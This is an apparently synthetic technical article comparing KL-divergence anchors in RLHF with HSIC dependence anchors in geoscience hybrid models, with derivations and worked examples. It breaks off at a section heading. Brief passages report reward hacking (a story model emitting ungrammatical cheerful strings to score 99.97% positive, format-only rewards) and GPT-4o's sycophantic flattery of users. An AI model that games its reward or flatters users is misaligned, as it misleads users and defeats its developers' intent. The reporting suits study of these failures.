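# Anchoring a model to a trusted reference by statistical dependence or by divergence

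## Why models are tied to a reference, and two ways to do it

In machine learning, an anchor is a training penalty or constraint that ties a model to a reference. The reference is any model or formula whose properties the developers want to keep, such as last month's version of a chatbot or an equation from oceanography. Further training can weaken those properties, and an anchor helps preserve them.

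Developers can tie a new model to a reference model in two ways. A divergence anchor penalizes differences between the two models' outputs on the same input. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning language models into assistants, normally includes one. A dependence anchor rewards the two models' outputs for varying together across inputs, even if they don't match on any single input. Researchers who estimate quantities such as ocean chlorophyll from satellite images have used dependence anchors to keep statistical models consistent with physics. It is an open question which kind better preserves the properties that made the reference trustworthy while letting the new model improve.

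### Fine-tuning and what it can damage

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so for any prompt it defines a probability distribution over whole responses. Researchers who treat a model this way call it a policy. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is any later training that fits it to a purpose. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two such stages for ChatGPT. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses, developers score them using reward signals, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely.

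RLHF takes its ratings from human judgement. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. People compared two summaries of the same post and picked the better one. A reward model learned to predict their picks and scored each summary accordingly. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the policy, the model writing the summaries, to earn higher scores. This score is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that training maximises in place of what the designers want. The policy began as a copy of the supervised model, which the team kept unchanged as the reference model.

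The first danger of training a model further without an anchor is forgetting, which means losing earlier abilities. The score covers only the new task, but training changes weights that also store the old skills. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in *CFA* with a three-layer network. They taught it to recognise items of clothing, then used reinforcement learning to teach it a second task with handwritten digits. Its accuracy on the digits came close to perfect, while its accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7% to 16.7%.

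The damage is easier to miss in a large model. Kumar and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL, an open family of models that take both images and text, on one subject area at a time. Scores on CountBenchQA, which tests counting objects in pictures, fell by as much as 67%. The average over all their benchmarks stayed flat because science and reasoning scores rose in the same runs.

The second danger is that a policy trained only to maximise a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for adding a penalty against a reference. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) rewarded a language model for continuing stories in a positive tone, as judged by a classifier of Amazon reviews. Without such a penalty, the model produced strings of cheerful words with no grammar, which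 the classifier rated 99.97% positive. In a milder case from *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model answering questions about charts was rewarded only for the format of its answers. Its reward grew 4.7-fold, but its accuracy grew only 1.1-fold.

Flawed scores also affect products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a fondness for goblins and gremlins in the company's models to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem. The habit then spread to conversations where users had not selected that personality.

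The sycophancy case was more serious. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company thinks a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably amplified the shift. It began to restore the earlier version three days after the release. The two episodes are evidence that scores go wrong in practice, but OpenAI mentions no anchor in either account, so they don't show whether an anchor would have helped. The rollback, which is the crudest remedy, recovered the old model's good behaviour but gave up whatever the update had improved.

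Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that with no penalty, the best possible policy gives all its probability to the single highest-scoring response to each prompt. Even if the score is accurate, the policy then never gives any other acceptable answer, including those that a minority of people prefer.

Geoscientists anchor their models for a different reason. Their statistical models usually start from scratch, so they have no earlier abilities to forget. But a model can fit the observations well and still break elementary laws such as the conservation of mass or energy, as Camps-Valls, Svendsen and colleagues (2020) warn in *Living in the Physics and Machine Learning Interplay for Earth Observation*. Data are often scarce too. In *Physics-aware nonparametric regression models for Earth data analysis*, Cortés-Andrés, Camps-Valls and colleagues (2022) had 919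 chlorophyll measurements for one task and, for another, only 136 data points with readings in 62 spectral bands each. Quite different models can fit such data about equally well, and a physical reference gives a reason to choose among them.

### Measuring difference and measuring dependence

The usual measure of difference in RLHF is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is the average log-ratio of one distribution's probabilities to another's, taken under the first. Suppose a prompt permits only the answers "yes" and "no". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the new model gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence of the new model from the reference is

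0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It also depends on their order, and swapping the two models gives about 0.74 bits for the same probabilities. Because of this asymmetry, KL is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it one.

Dependence starts from a different object, the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of two quantities. Imagine that both models answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and that each answers "yes" to 50 of them. Those two totals do not reveal whether the models chose the same 50 questions. The joint distribution does, and the same totals are compatible with very different patterns:

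| Pattern | Both "yes" | Only reference "yes" | Only new model "yes" | Both "no" | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical answers | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 bit |
| Mostly the same | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.28 bits |
| Unrelated | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 bits |
| Always opposite | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 bit |

In the "unrelated" row, the answers are statistically independent. Knowing the reference model's answer leaves the odds on the new model's answer at fifty-fifty, and each combination of answers has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. A fifty-fifty answer carries one bit of uncertainty. The reference model's answer removes all of it when the two models' answers are always identical, and also when they are always opposite, because either answer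 then determines the other. Mutual information therefore measures how predictable one model's answer is from the other's, whether or not they agree.

Mutual information is also a KL divergence, that of the joint distribution of two quantities from the distribution they would have if they were independent. Both anchors therefore use KL divergence but differ in what they compare.

A divergence anchor compares two output distributions on one input. The 0.53-bit penalty above depended only on a single prompt. Developers who use RLHF average such penalties over many prompts, but each penalty is meaningful on its own. Implementations commonly also split the penalty across the individual tokens, or word fragments, of a response.

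Dependence is a property of paired outputs over many inputs, so it has no value for a single input. If an ocean formula gives 2.0 for one patch of sea and a statistical model gives 2.3, the gap is 0.3, but that pair alone can't show whether the two vary together. The same is true of language models, even though their responses are random. When two models respond to one fixed prompt, each samples its response separately, so the responses are independent at that prompt, however similar the models are. Any dependence between them comes from changing the prompt.

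A dependence anchor therefore needs a set of cases, and the choice of cases affects the estimate. Cortés-Andrés and colleagues estimate dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which uses the similarities between all pairs of samples, so changing one prediction alters its relation to every other prediction in the set. Nearly identical inputs would provide little information about dependence, since neither model's output would vary much.

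### Two fields with different references

The two literatures differ in more than the choice of penalty, so their results are hard to compare. In RLHF, the reference is usually the policy's own starting point. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes the initial supervised model as the near-universal choice. Lambert adds in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that developers sometimes use an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning instead. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference, the divergence starts at zero, and the anchor acts only as training moves the policy away.

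In the geoscience work, the reference comes from outside the model and may be a published formula, a simulation or a separate field measurement. The statistical model did not start as the reference and may never come to resemble it, so the anchor pulls the model towards something new. The reference can also estimate a different quantity from the model. Cortés-Andrés and colleagues tied predictions of leaf area index, the area of leaf per unit of ground, to measurements of vegetation cover, the fraction of the ground that green plants occupy. In their data the index ran up to 6.3, while cover cannot exceed 1. Penalising the difference between the two numbers would make no sense, but it is reasonable to expect them to rise and fall together.

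The outputs also differ in form. RLHF deals in text, and two language models with the same vocabulary assign probabilities to the same possible responses, as KL requires. The geoscience models output numbers. A single number has no distribution to put into the KL formula, but the squared difference between two predictions for the same input is a natural counterpart to a divergence anchor. If each prediction is the centre of a bell curve of fixed width, the KL divergence is proportional to that squared difference. Using a dependence anchor for a language model takes an extra step, because text has no numerical value that can rise or fall. One must first choose something to compute, such as a score for each response or the model's internal features.

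Each field's usual choice of anchor therefore depends a good deal on which reference is available. RLHF developers have a frozen copy of the model with the same set of possible outputs, while geoscientists often have a related quantity on another scale. These habits don't show that either anchor keeps more of what matters.

### Three things a reference may be trusted for

Which properties of the reference matter depends on why developers trusted it. They may have trusted its exact behaviour, in which case they want the model to give the same output as the reference on a given input, or nearly the same. Ziegler and colleagues relied on their reference partly in this way. They asked people to judge only the style of the continuations and counted on closeness to the original language model to keep the text coherent and on topic. The original model already produced coherent text, even though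 nobody had defined coherence.

Sometimes only a reference's ranking of cases can be trusted. The ocean formulas that Cortés-Andrés and colleagues used estimate chlorophyll from ratios of blue or blue-green to green light. Suppose one of them gave half the true concentration everywhere. It would still rank every patch of sea correctly by chlorophyll concentration. A new model would inherit the error if it copied the readings, but could correct it if it kept only the ranking. Similarly, a language model might be overconfident in all its answers but still more confident in the right ones than in the wrong ones.

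The third possibility is a rule that the reference never breaks. A physical simulation may predict river flow poorly but still conserve water, so that rainfall always equals the sum of evaporation, runoff and the change in storage. For a chat model, the rule might be to refuse any request for help with building a weapon. Such rules also have to survive later training by other people. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) addresses the case where someone fine-tunes a model again after RLHF, and tracks the model's safety and helpfulness scores.

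A single violation breaks a rule, whereas a small error in the other two properties, behaviour and ranking, usually matters little. Averages can hide that violation, since a model that refuses 999 of 1,000 dangerous requests has almost the same average score as one that refuses them all. Where scientists can write the rule as an equation, they can penalise violations directly, without a reference model. Developers of language models have no equation for a harmful answer, so they often have to use the reference model's behaviour in place of the rule.

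## The KL penalty in RLHF

RLHF builds its divergence anchor into the training objective by subtracting KL from the reward. For a given prompt, let q(y) be the probability that the frozen reference model gives to response y, p(y) the probability that the policy gives it, and r(y) its reward. Training looks for the policy that maximises

J(p) = E_p[r(y)] − β KL(p‖q), with KL(p‖q) = E_p[log(p(y)/q(y))].

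E_p is the average over responses drawn from the policy. Developers choose β, the positive amount of reward subtracted for each unit of divergence. The form comes from optimal control, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it from there to the story-writing experiments of Ziegler and colleagues.

### The best policy under the penalty

This objective has an exact solution, which Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022), derive in a few lines. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they fit inside one average. The reward r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), which lets the two merge into a single logarithm:

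J(p) = −β E_p[log( p(y) / (q(y) exp(r(y)/β)) )].

The values q(y) exp(r(y)/β) need not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into a probability distribution, p*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, and the objective becomes

J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p‖p*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when p equals p* and negative otherwise, so the best policy is p*, the reference reweighted by exp(reward/β). Korbak and colleagues conclude that penalised reinforcement learning is a way of matching a target distribution. That target is p*, which differs from the reference.

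Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the weights are 0.7, 0.2 × e ≈ 0.54 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.98, gives the β = 1 row below. KL is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference |
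|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| 0.1 | <0.001 | <0.001 | >0.999 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

A large β keeps the policy near the reference, and a small β lets it move further away to increase the reward. The last row is close to the limit, a policy that always answers C, which has a KL of log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30 nats. Because this KL is finite, a large enough reward will outweigh the penalty for dropping every other answer the reference would have given.

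Dividing p* for one answer by p* for another cancels Z and leaves

p*(a)/p*(b) = q(a)/q(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

If two responses earn the same reward, the best policy keeps exactly the reference's odds between them, whatever the value of β. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives the same result for groups of responses with equal reward. The penalty thus preserves the reference's behaviour most faithfully among responses that the reward does not distinguish.

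If the reference gives an answer zero probability, multiplying by any reward factor leaves it at zero, and a policy that used the answer anyway would have infinite KL. At β = 1, a fourth answer with a reward of 10 would never appear in the example if its reference probability were zero. If its reference probability were 0.001 and the other three answers shared the rest in their old proportions, the best policy would give it a probability of 92%.

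Language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so exact zeros are rare. Very small probabilities are a more practical problem, because the policy learns from responses it has generated and will almost never generate a one-in-a-billion answer, with or without a KL penalty.

### How the penalty reaches individual tokens

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum with one term per token. Suppose the policy gives the three tokens of a short response probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, and the reference gives them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The log-ratios are 0, 0.41 and −0.29, which add up to 0.12. The third token slightly lowers the penalty because the policy gives it a lower probability than the reference does. The total for a single response can be negative, but the average over the policy's responses is the KL divergence,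 which can't be negative.

The reward usually arrives only at the end of the response, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, while the penalty has a term for every token. Lambert describes two ways to apply these terms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in early RLHF, traditionally subtracts them from the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and scores each against the group's average, adds them directly to the loss.

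The placement matters because each token also affects the text that follows. An early word can incur no penalty itself but lead to a passage where the policy differs greatly from the reference. Differentiating each token's own penalty misses this effect, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) accounts for it with a separate term in the gradient.

### Forward and reverse KL

The penalty above is reverse KL, which averages over the policy's responses, while forward KL, KL(q‖p), averages over the reference's responses. In the earlier yes-or-no example, reverse KL was 0.53 bits and forward KL was 0.74 bits.

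Reverse KL penalizes the policy for giving answers the reference would not give, while forward KL penalizes it for no longer giving answers the reference would. A policy that always answers C has a reverse KL of 2.30 nats, but its forward KL is infinite because it never answers A or B. If a policy instead puts 10% of its probability on an answer the reference never gives and scales the reference's probabilities down evenly to make room, its reverse KL is infinite and its forward KL is only 0.11 nats.

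The direction of the penalty also changes the best policy. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives answer A a probability of about one in 70 million under a reverse penalty and 3.5% under a forward penalty of the same strength, though the forward penalty lowers the reward somewhat.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from Meituan and Nanyang Technological University, works out this cost for tasks where an answer earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Under reverse KL, the best policy multiplies the reference's odds of a right answer by exp(1/β). Under forward KL, if the reference is right with probability c, the best policy is right with probability

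[1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βc)] / 2.

If the reference model is right 10% of the time, β = 1 allows the trained model to be right 23% of the time under reverse KL and 32% under forward KL. At β = 0.1, reverse KL allows the higher accuracy, 99.96% compared with 91% under forward KL. Accuracy stays below 100% under both penalties for any β > 0.

The paper attributes the shortfall to the full KL penalty restricting too much. The penalty limits changes in how often the policy is right, how it divides its probability among right answers, and how it divides the rest among wrong ones. Only the division among right answers seems worth keeping. The paper's alternative, correctness-conditioned KL, penalises changes in that division alone, so its best policy is always right and keeps the reference's mix of right answers. The method needs a reliable way to check answers, which developers often lack outside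 mathematics and code.

The team tested the penalties by training Qwen3 models on maths and then on chat. They scaled the maths results so that 100 is the score before chat training and 0 is the score after chat training without a penalty. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 26 with reverse KL, 73 with forward KL and 75 with the conditioned version. With each penalty, it learned chat about as well as it did without one. The 4-billion-parameter model lost more maths performance with reverse KL than with no penalty.

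These results favour forward KL, but they don't isolate the effect of its direction. Computing forward KL means training on responses sampled from the reference, so some of the benefit may come from rehearsing those responses.

### Other divergences

Both directions of KL belong to a wider family, the f-divergences. Each member starts from a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and averages it over the reference's responses:

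D_f(p‖q) = E_q[f(p(y)/q(y))].

The function f determines how heavily each ratio between the two models' probabilities is penalized. Choosing f(x) = x log x gives reverse KL, −log x gives forward KL, and ½|x − 1| gives total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Adding (x − 1)² to x log x gives a mixture of chi-squared and KL that penalizes large ratios much more. A policy that always answers C, ten times as often as the reference, has a penalty of 2.3 under reverse KL and 11.3 under the mixture.

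Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* that, for the family as a whole, the best policy is again the reference multiplied by a function of the reward. The function is the inverse of f's derivative, applied to (r(y) − λ)/β, where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This gives an exponential for reverse KL and β/(λ − r(y)) for forward KL. The forward KL function shrinks far more slowly as the reward falls, which is why answer A survived above.

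The result requires the reference to give every answer nonzero probability and f to have an invertible derivative that is undefined at zero. The condition on f excludes total variation and pure chi-squared but allows the mixture and both directions of KL.

The main theorems bound how quickly a learner improves when it repeatedly generates pairs of answers, sees which one people prefer, and updates its estimate of the reward. With one sampling method, the total shortfall over T rounds grows no faster than log T. With another, the remaining gap after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/T. These rates hold for every divergence that meets the conditions, and only the constants differ. The constant is 1 for reverse KL, smaller for the chi-squared mixture, and at least 1 for forward KL. In simulations with ten possible answers, the mixture also came closer to its optimum than reverse KL did.

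The theorems assume that the true reward is among a finite set of candidates. More importantly for the choice of anchor, they measure a learner's shortfall against the best policy under the penalised objective. They show how fast the learner reaches that policy, but not whether the learner has kept what made the reference trustworthy.

### Penalties that change during training

A fixed β can become too strong or too weak during training. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture from his RLHF course, Lambert describes how Ziegler and colleagues addressed this by choosing a target KL and letting a controller adjust β. At each step, the controller subtracts the target from the measured KL, divides the result by the target, and limits this error to between −0.2 and 0.2. It then multiplies β by 1 + 0.1 × error. β can therefore rise by at most 2% a step, so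 it needs about 35 steps to double. The method lets runs with different random seeds end at a similar KL, which makes them easier to compare. Lambert adds that developers have since returned to a small fixed β, if they use one at all.

Newer proposals vary β with how well the model's responses score. *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (Fan, Wei et al., 2025) subtracts from a base coefficient each response's advantage, which is how much better it scored than the average for its prompt. In the language model experiments, the base was 0.04 and advantages were limited to between −0.04 and 0.04, so β ranged from 0 for the best responses to 0.08 for the worst. *FG-ExPO* (2026) adjusts β for each batch of questions, lowering it when the policy gets most of them wrong and raising it when they are easy.

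Both methods relax the anchor according to the same score that training maximises. This is reasonable when the score is accurate, but if the score overrates a bad response, Fan and colleagues' rule also removes the penalty that might have discouraged it.

Developers can also change the reference during training. *REVA-PO* (2026), a paper on writing chest X-ray reports, does this because a fixed reference keeps the policy near its starting point. If training reaches the closed-form optimum, makes that policy the new reference and repeats with the same rewards, the reward factors multiply. Two rounds at β = 1 therefore give the β = 0.5 row of the table, and m rounds at strength β have the same effect as one round at β/m. The tie to the original model weakens with each round, even though the penalty within each round stays at full strength.

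Besides the penalty for diverging from the starting model, the usual RLHF set-up has a second anchor, the current policy, which moves during training. PPO limits how far each update can move from the current policy by clipping the ratio between new and old token probabilities. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two limits increasingly conflict as the current policy moves away from the starting model, because fewer policies are close to both.

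They replace the pair with a single penalty, β times a weighted average of two KL terms. A fraction α of the weight goes to the KL from the starting model and 1 − α to the KL from the current policy. They prove that this is equivalent to one KL penalty against a blended reference, which is proportional to

(starting probability)^α × (current probability)^(1 − α).

In the three-answer example, if the current policy is the β = 1 row and α is 0.5, the blend is 0.54, 0.25 and 0.21, the same as the β = 2 row. The blend changes as the policy does. With fixed rewards, repeated updates settle at the optimum for an ordinary penalty of strength αβ against the starting model. In principle, then, the unified penalty reaches the same policy as a weaker fixed penalty, and the practical difference is in how training gets there.

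That difference helped in tests. On 1,000 prompts from a helpfulness dataset, a language-model judge preferred standard PPO to the starting model 81% of the time. The two versions with the combined penalty reached 88% and 90%. These win rates measure improvement but give little information about how many of the starting model's other abilities survived.

### Why reasoning training dropped the term

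In 2025 several teams that trained models to reason removed the KL penalty. The best-known case is *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua University. A rule checked the model's final answer to each mathematics problem and gave a reward of 1 if it was correct and −1 otherwise. The team reasoned that RLHF tries to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from the original, whereas learning to write long chains of reasoning changes the output distribution a great deal, so they judged the penalty unnecessary for that purpose.

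DAPO scored 50 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, against 30 for a plain GRPO run on the same base model. DAPO attributes that gain to five changes, such as filtering out questions that the model always or never solved. Removing the KL penalty isn't one of the five, so the result doesn't show that the removal helped. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, followed DAPO in leaving out the penalty.

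*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept the penalty but found that the best strength varied by domain. In mathematics, a weak penalty or none at all could give better results.

With checkable rewards, the KL penalty probably doesn't keep the optimal policy from being accurate. At β = 0.04, the value Fan and colleagues used for their GRPO baseline, a reward of 1 for right answers multiplies their odds by exp(25), or about 70 billion, so the optimal policy would almost always be right. If a penalty this small hurts, it probably does so by slowing training. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large Chinese language model, reports removing the term from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement".

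Even with a perfect reward, a policy trained without the KL penalty may give only one of several acceptable answers, a danger that Raheja and Pochhi describe. With any positive β, however small, the best policy keeps the reference's relative probabilities among correct answers.

According to Lambert's lecture, the trend continued in 2026 as training moved to agents that use tools over many turns. Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. In experiments for TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe uses β = 0. Lambert also argues that checkable rewards are much harder to over-optimise than learned ones, which makes the penalty less necessary.

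There is less reason to drop the KL penalty in RLHF, because the reward is only a model of human judgement. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) still do so in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, arguing that staying near a reference also suppresses useful improvement. They correct the reward for its uncertainty and use KL only to monitor drift.

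Many 2026 recipes still limit divergence, but they measure it from the policy that generated the training data. Agents can take minutes to finish a task, so the model being trained has often been updated by the time their results arrive. The software that generates text may also compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, therefore measures KL from the data-generating policy and uses no separate reference model. Such a limit can be essential for stability. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that errors rose during training when the limit was removed from a GRPO baseline whose reward came only at the end. But the data-generating policy is a recent copy of the model in training, so staying close to it slows change without preserving anything in particular from the original model.

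GLM-5's developers removed the KL penalty while training the model to reason. They also found that training on one goal after another eroded earlier skills, so they added a final stage to recover them. In that stage, checkpoints from the earlier stages serve as teachers. The model responds to prompts from each teacher's training data, and the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the model's replaces the usual advantage for each token. Averaged over the model's responses, this signal is the negative reverse KL from the teacher, so the final stage trains the model on divergence alone.

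## The dependence penalty in hybrid geoscience models

Hybrid models in the geosciences combine a statistical model with scientific knowledge, often by making a physical formula one component of the predictor. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) warns that a flexible enough statistical component can fit the data by itself and leave the formula unused. Developers then need a penalty that makes the model rely on the formula, but the right penalty is unclear for complicated architectures.

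Physics-aware kernel learning, the method that Cortés-Andrés and colleagues proposed, keeps the formula outside the predictor. The statistical model makes the predictions alone, and the formula enters only through a dependence anchor in the training loss. For n training cases with inputs x_i, observations y_i and reference values s_i, the method looks for the function f that minimises

(1/n) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)² + (λ/n) ‖f‖² + μ HSIC(f, s).

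The sum of squared errors measures how well f fits the observations. The norm ‖f‖ grows as f becomes less smooth, so the λ term discourages overfitting. HSIC measures the dependence between the predictions and the reference values. Because training minimises the total, a negative μ rewards dependence and a positive μ penalises it. When μ = 0, the method reduces to kernel ridge regression, a standard way to fit smooth functions to data.

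The method needs the reference values only during training, and the finished model predicts from the inputs alone.

### A fairness penalty with its sign reversed

The loss comes from research on algorithmic fairness. *Fair Kernel Learning* (Pérez-Suay, Laparra and colleagues, 2017) used it with a positive μ to predict quantities such as income while keeping the predictions independent of gender or race. Deleting the protected attribute from the inputs is not enough, because other inputs that correlate with it carry the same information.

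Cleaning those other inputs can also fail. Li, Perez-Suay and colleagues (2019), in *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness*, built an artificial dataset in which one input correlated with the protected attribute. After they removed the correlated part, the rest of that input was useless by itself for predicting the target. A penalty on the predictions avoids this problem because it leaves the inputs unchanged.

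An earlier fairness method penalised a simplified estimate of mutual information, but it had no formula for the best model and could handle only one protected attribute at a time. Pérez-Suay and colleagues chose HSIC because it removed both restrictions. In a test on synthetic data, their method was as fair as a kernel ridge regression that ignored the protected attribute, and its prediction error was about 30% lower.

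Camps-Valls and colleagues then proposed using the same penalty for physics. They reasoned that a physically consistent model's predictions should depend on the physical process, just as a fair model's predictions should be independent of a protected attribute. They still called the method fair kernel learning. Cortés-Andrés and colleagues kept both signs of μ, and in one climate example they used a positive μ to stop an estimate of warming from varying with El Niño.

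The two uses differ in more than the sign of μ. Penalizing dependence has a definite end point, because HSIC can't fall below zero and a model that gives the same prediction everywhere reaches zero. Rewarding dependence has no such end point in the version of HSIC these methods use, which causes trouble when μ is strongly negative.

### Computing HSIC by hand

*Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) introduced HSIC. It uses kernels, which are functions that score how similar two values are. HSIC is high when pairs of cases with similar predictions also tend to have similar reference values.

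The calculation starts with two n × n tables of similarities, M for the predictions and L for the reference values. To centre L, one subtracts from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adds back the mean of the whole table. In matrix notation, the centred table is C = HLH, where H is the identity matrix minus a matrix whose entries are all 1/n. The estimate is then

HSIC = (1/n²) Tr(MHLH) = (1/n²) Σ M_ij C_ij,

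with the sum running over all pairs of cases i and j.

Suppose an ocean formula gives four patches of sea the ratings 0, 0, 1 and 1. Let the similarity of two ratings at distance d be 2^(−d²). This is a squared-exponential kernel, the type that Cortés-Andrés and colleagues used for their reference values, with a width that gives round numbers here. The matrix L of similarities has a 1 for each pair of equal ratings and 0.5 for each pair of different ratings. Every row and column of L has a mean of 0.75, so centring lowers each entry by 0.75, leaving 0.25 in the eight entries for equal ratings and −0.25 in the other eight.

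If the model predicts 1, 1, 2 and 2, M equals L. The products add up to 8 × 1 × 0.25 − 8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 1, and dividing by 16 gives an HSIC of 0.0625. If the model predicts 1, 2, 1 and 2, both groups of patches have the same predictions, so the products cancel and HSIC is zero.

The table below adds three more sets of predictions. In the last column, a linear kernel replaces the original kernel on the predictions, so the similarity of two predictions is their product.

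| Predictions | HSIC, squared-exponential kernel | HSIC, linear kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 1, 3 | 0.033 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 4, 4 | 0.117 | 0.25 |
| 10, 10, 20, 20 | 0.125 | 6.25 |

With the squared-exponential kernel, HSIC cannot exceed 0.125 in this example, however far apart the predictions are. With the linear kernel, doubling the predictions quadruples HSIC. The linear kernel also fails to detect the dependence in the third row, where the average prediction is 2 in both groups but only the second group varies.

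Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, give an equivalent definition that explains the difference. HSIC is the average squared covariance between the two variables after a randomly drawn function is applied to each. A flexible kernel produces functions of many shapes, so some of them will reveal a dependence that ordinary covariance misses. In one of their examples, X is nonzero only when Y is zero, and the covariance of X and Y is zero, but the covariance between the indicators of "X is nonzero" and "Y is zero" is 0.25. A linear kernel produces only functions that multiply a variable by a constant, so it adds nothing to ordinary covariance on that side.

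Kernels also exist for data other than numbers. In *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues used kernels on strings of text to test for dependence between English records of the Canadian parliament and their French translations. HSIC could therefore compare the responses of two language models without first scoring each response, although the result would depend on which strings the kernel treats as similar.

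### The closed-form solution

Physics-aware kernel learning uses the linear kernel on the predictions. If f is the column of predictions for the training cases, then M = ffᵀ and the penalty becomes

μ HSIC = (μ/n²) fᵀCf,

which is a quadratic form in the predictions. The fit and smoothness terms are also quadratic, so calculus gives the solution directly.

Kernel ridge regression predicts from the similarity between a new input and each training input:

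f(x) = Σ α_j k(x, x_j).

Kanagawa and colleagues show why functions of this form are enough. Any candidate function is the sum of a function of this form and a remainder that is zero at every training input. The remainder adds to the norm without affecting the fit, so the best function has none. HSIC also depends only on the predictions at the training inputs, so the same argument applies with the extra penalty.

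Let K be the table of similarities between training inputs and α the column of weights. The predictions are then Kα and the squared norm is αᵀKα, which turns the loss into

(1/n) ‖Kα − y‖² + (λ/n) αᵀKα + (μ/n²) αᵀKCKα.

Setting the gradient to zero and multiplying by n/2 gives

K[(K + λI + (μ/n)CK)α − y] = 0,

where I is the identity matrix. Choosing α to make the square bracket zero solves the equation:

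α = (K + λI + (μ/n)CK)⁻¹ y.

Cortés-Andrés and colleagues write λ/n and μ/n² instead of λ and μ/n, which corresponds to summing the squared errors rather than averaging them. Their appendix also omits one K from the penalty, and Li and colleagues give the full formula.

The formula requires one matrix inversion for each value of μ, so researchers can compare many anchor strengths with little computation. It depends on the linear kernel, however. A squared-exponential kernel would put the predictions inside exponentials, making the equation for α nonlinear.

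With this choice, the penalty responds only when the average prediction varies with the reference. Cortés-Andrés and colleagues describe HSIC as capturing every kind of dependence, which is true of the general measure with suitable kernels but not of the penalty in their solution. In the fairness setting, Li and colleagues call the weaker goal of equal average predictions fairness in expectation. They note that a model could meet it by predicting the same average income for men and women while still placing only one gender in the top 10% of earners. The limitation probably matters less in geoscience, where researchers want predictions to follow the reference and have little reason to reward a change in the predictions' spread alone.

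The kernel on the reference values remains flexible, so the relation need not be linear. Predictions can also receive the reward if they peak at intermediate reference values or fall as the reference rises.

### Why a strong reward leaves no minimum

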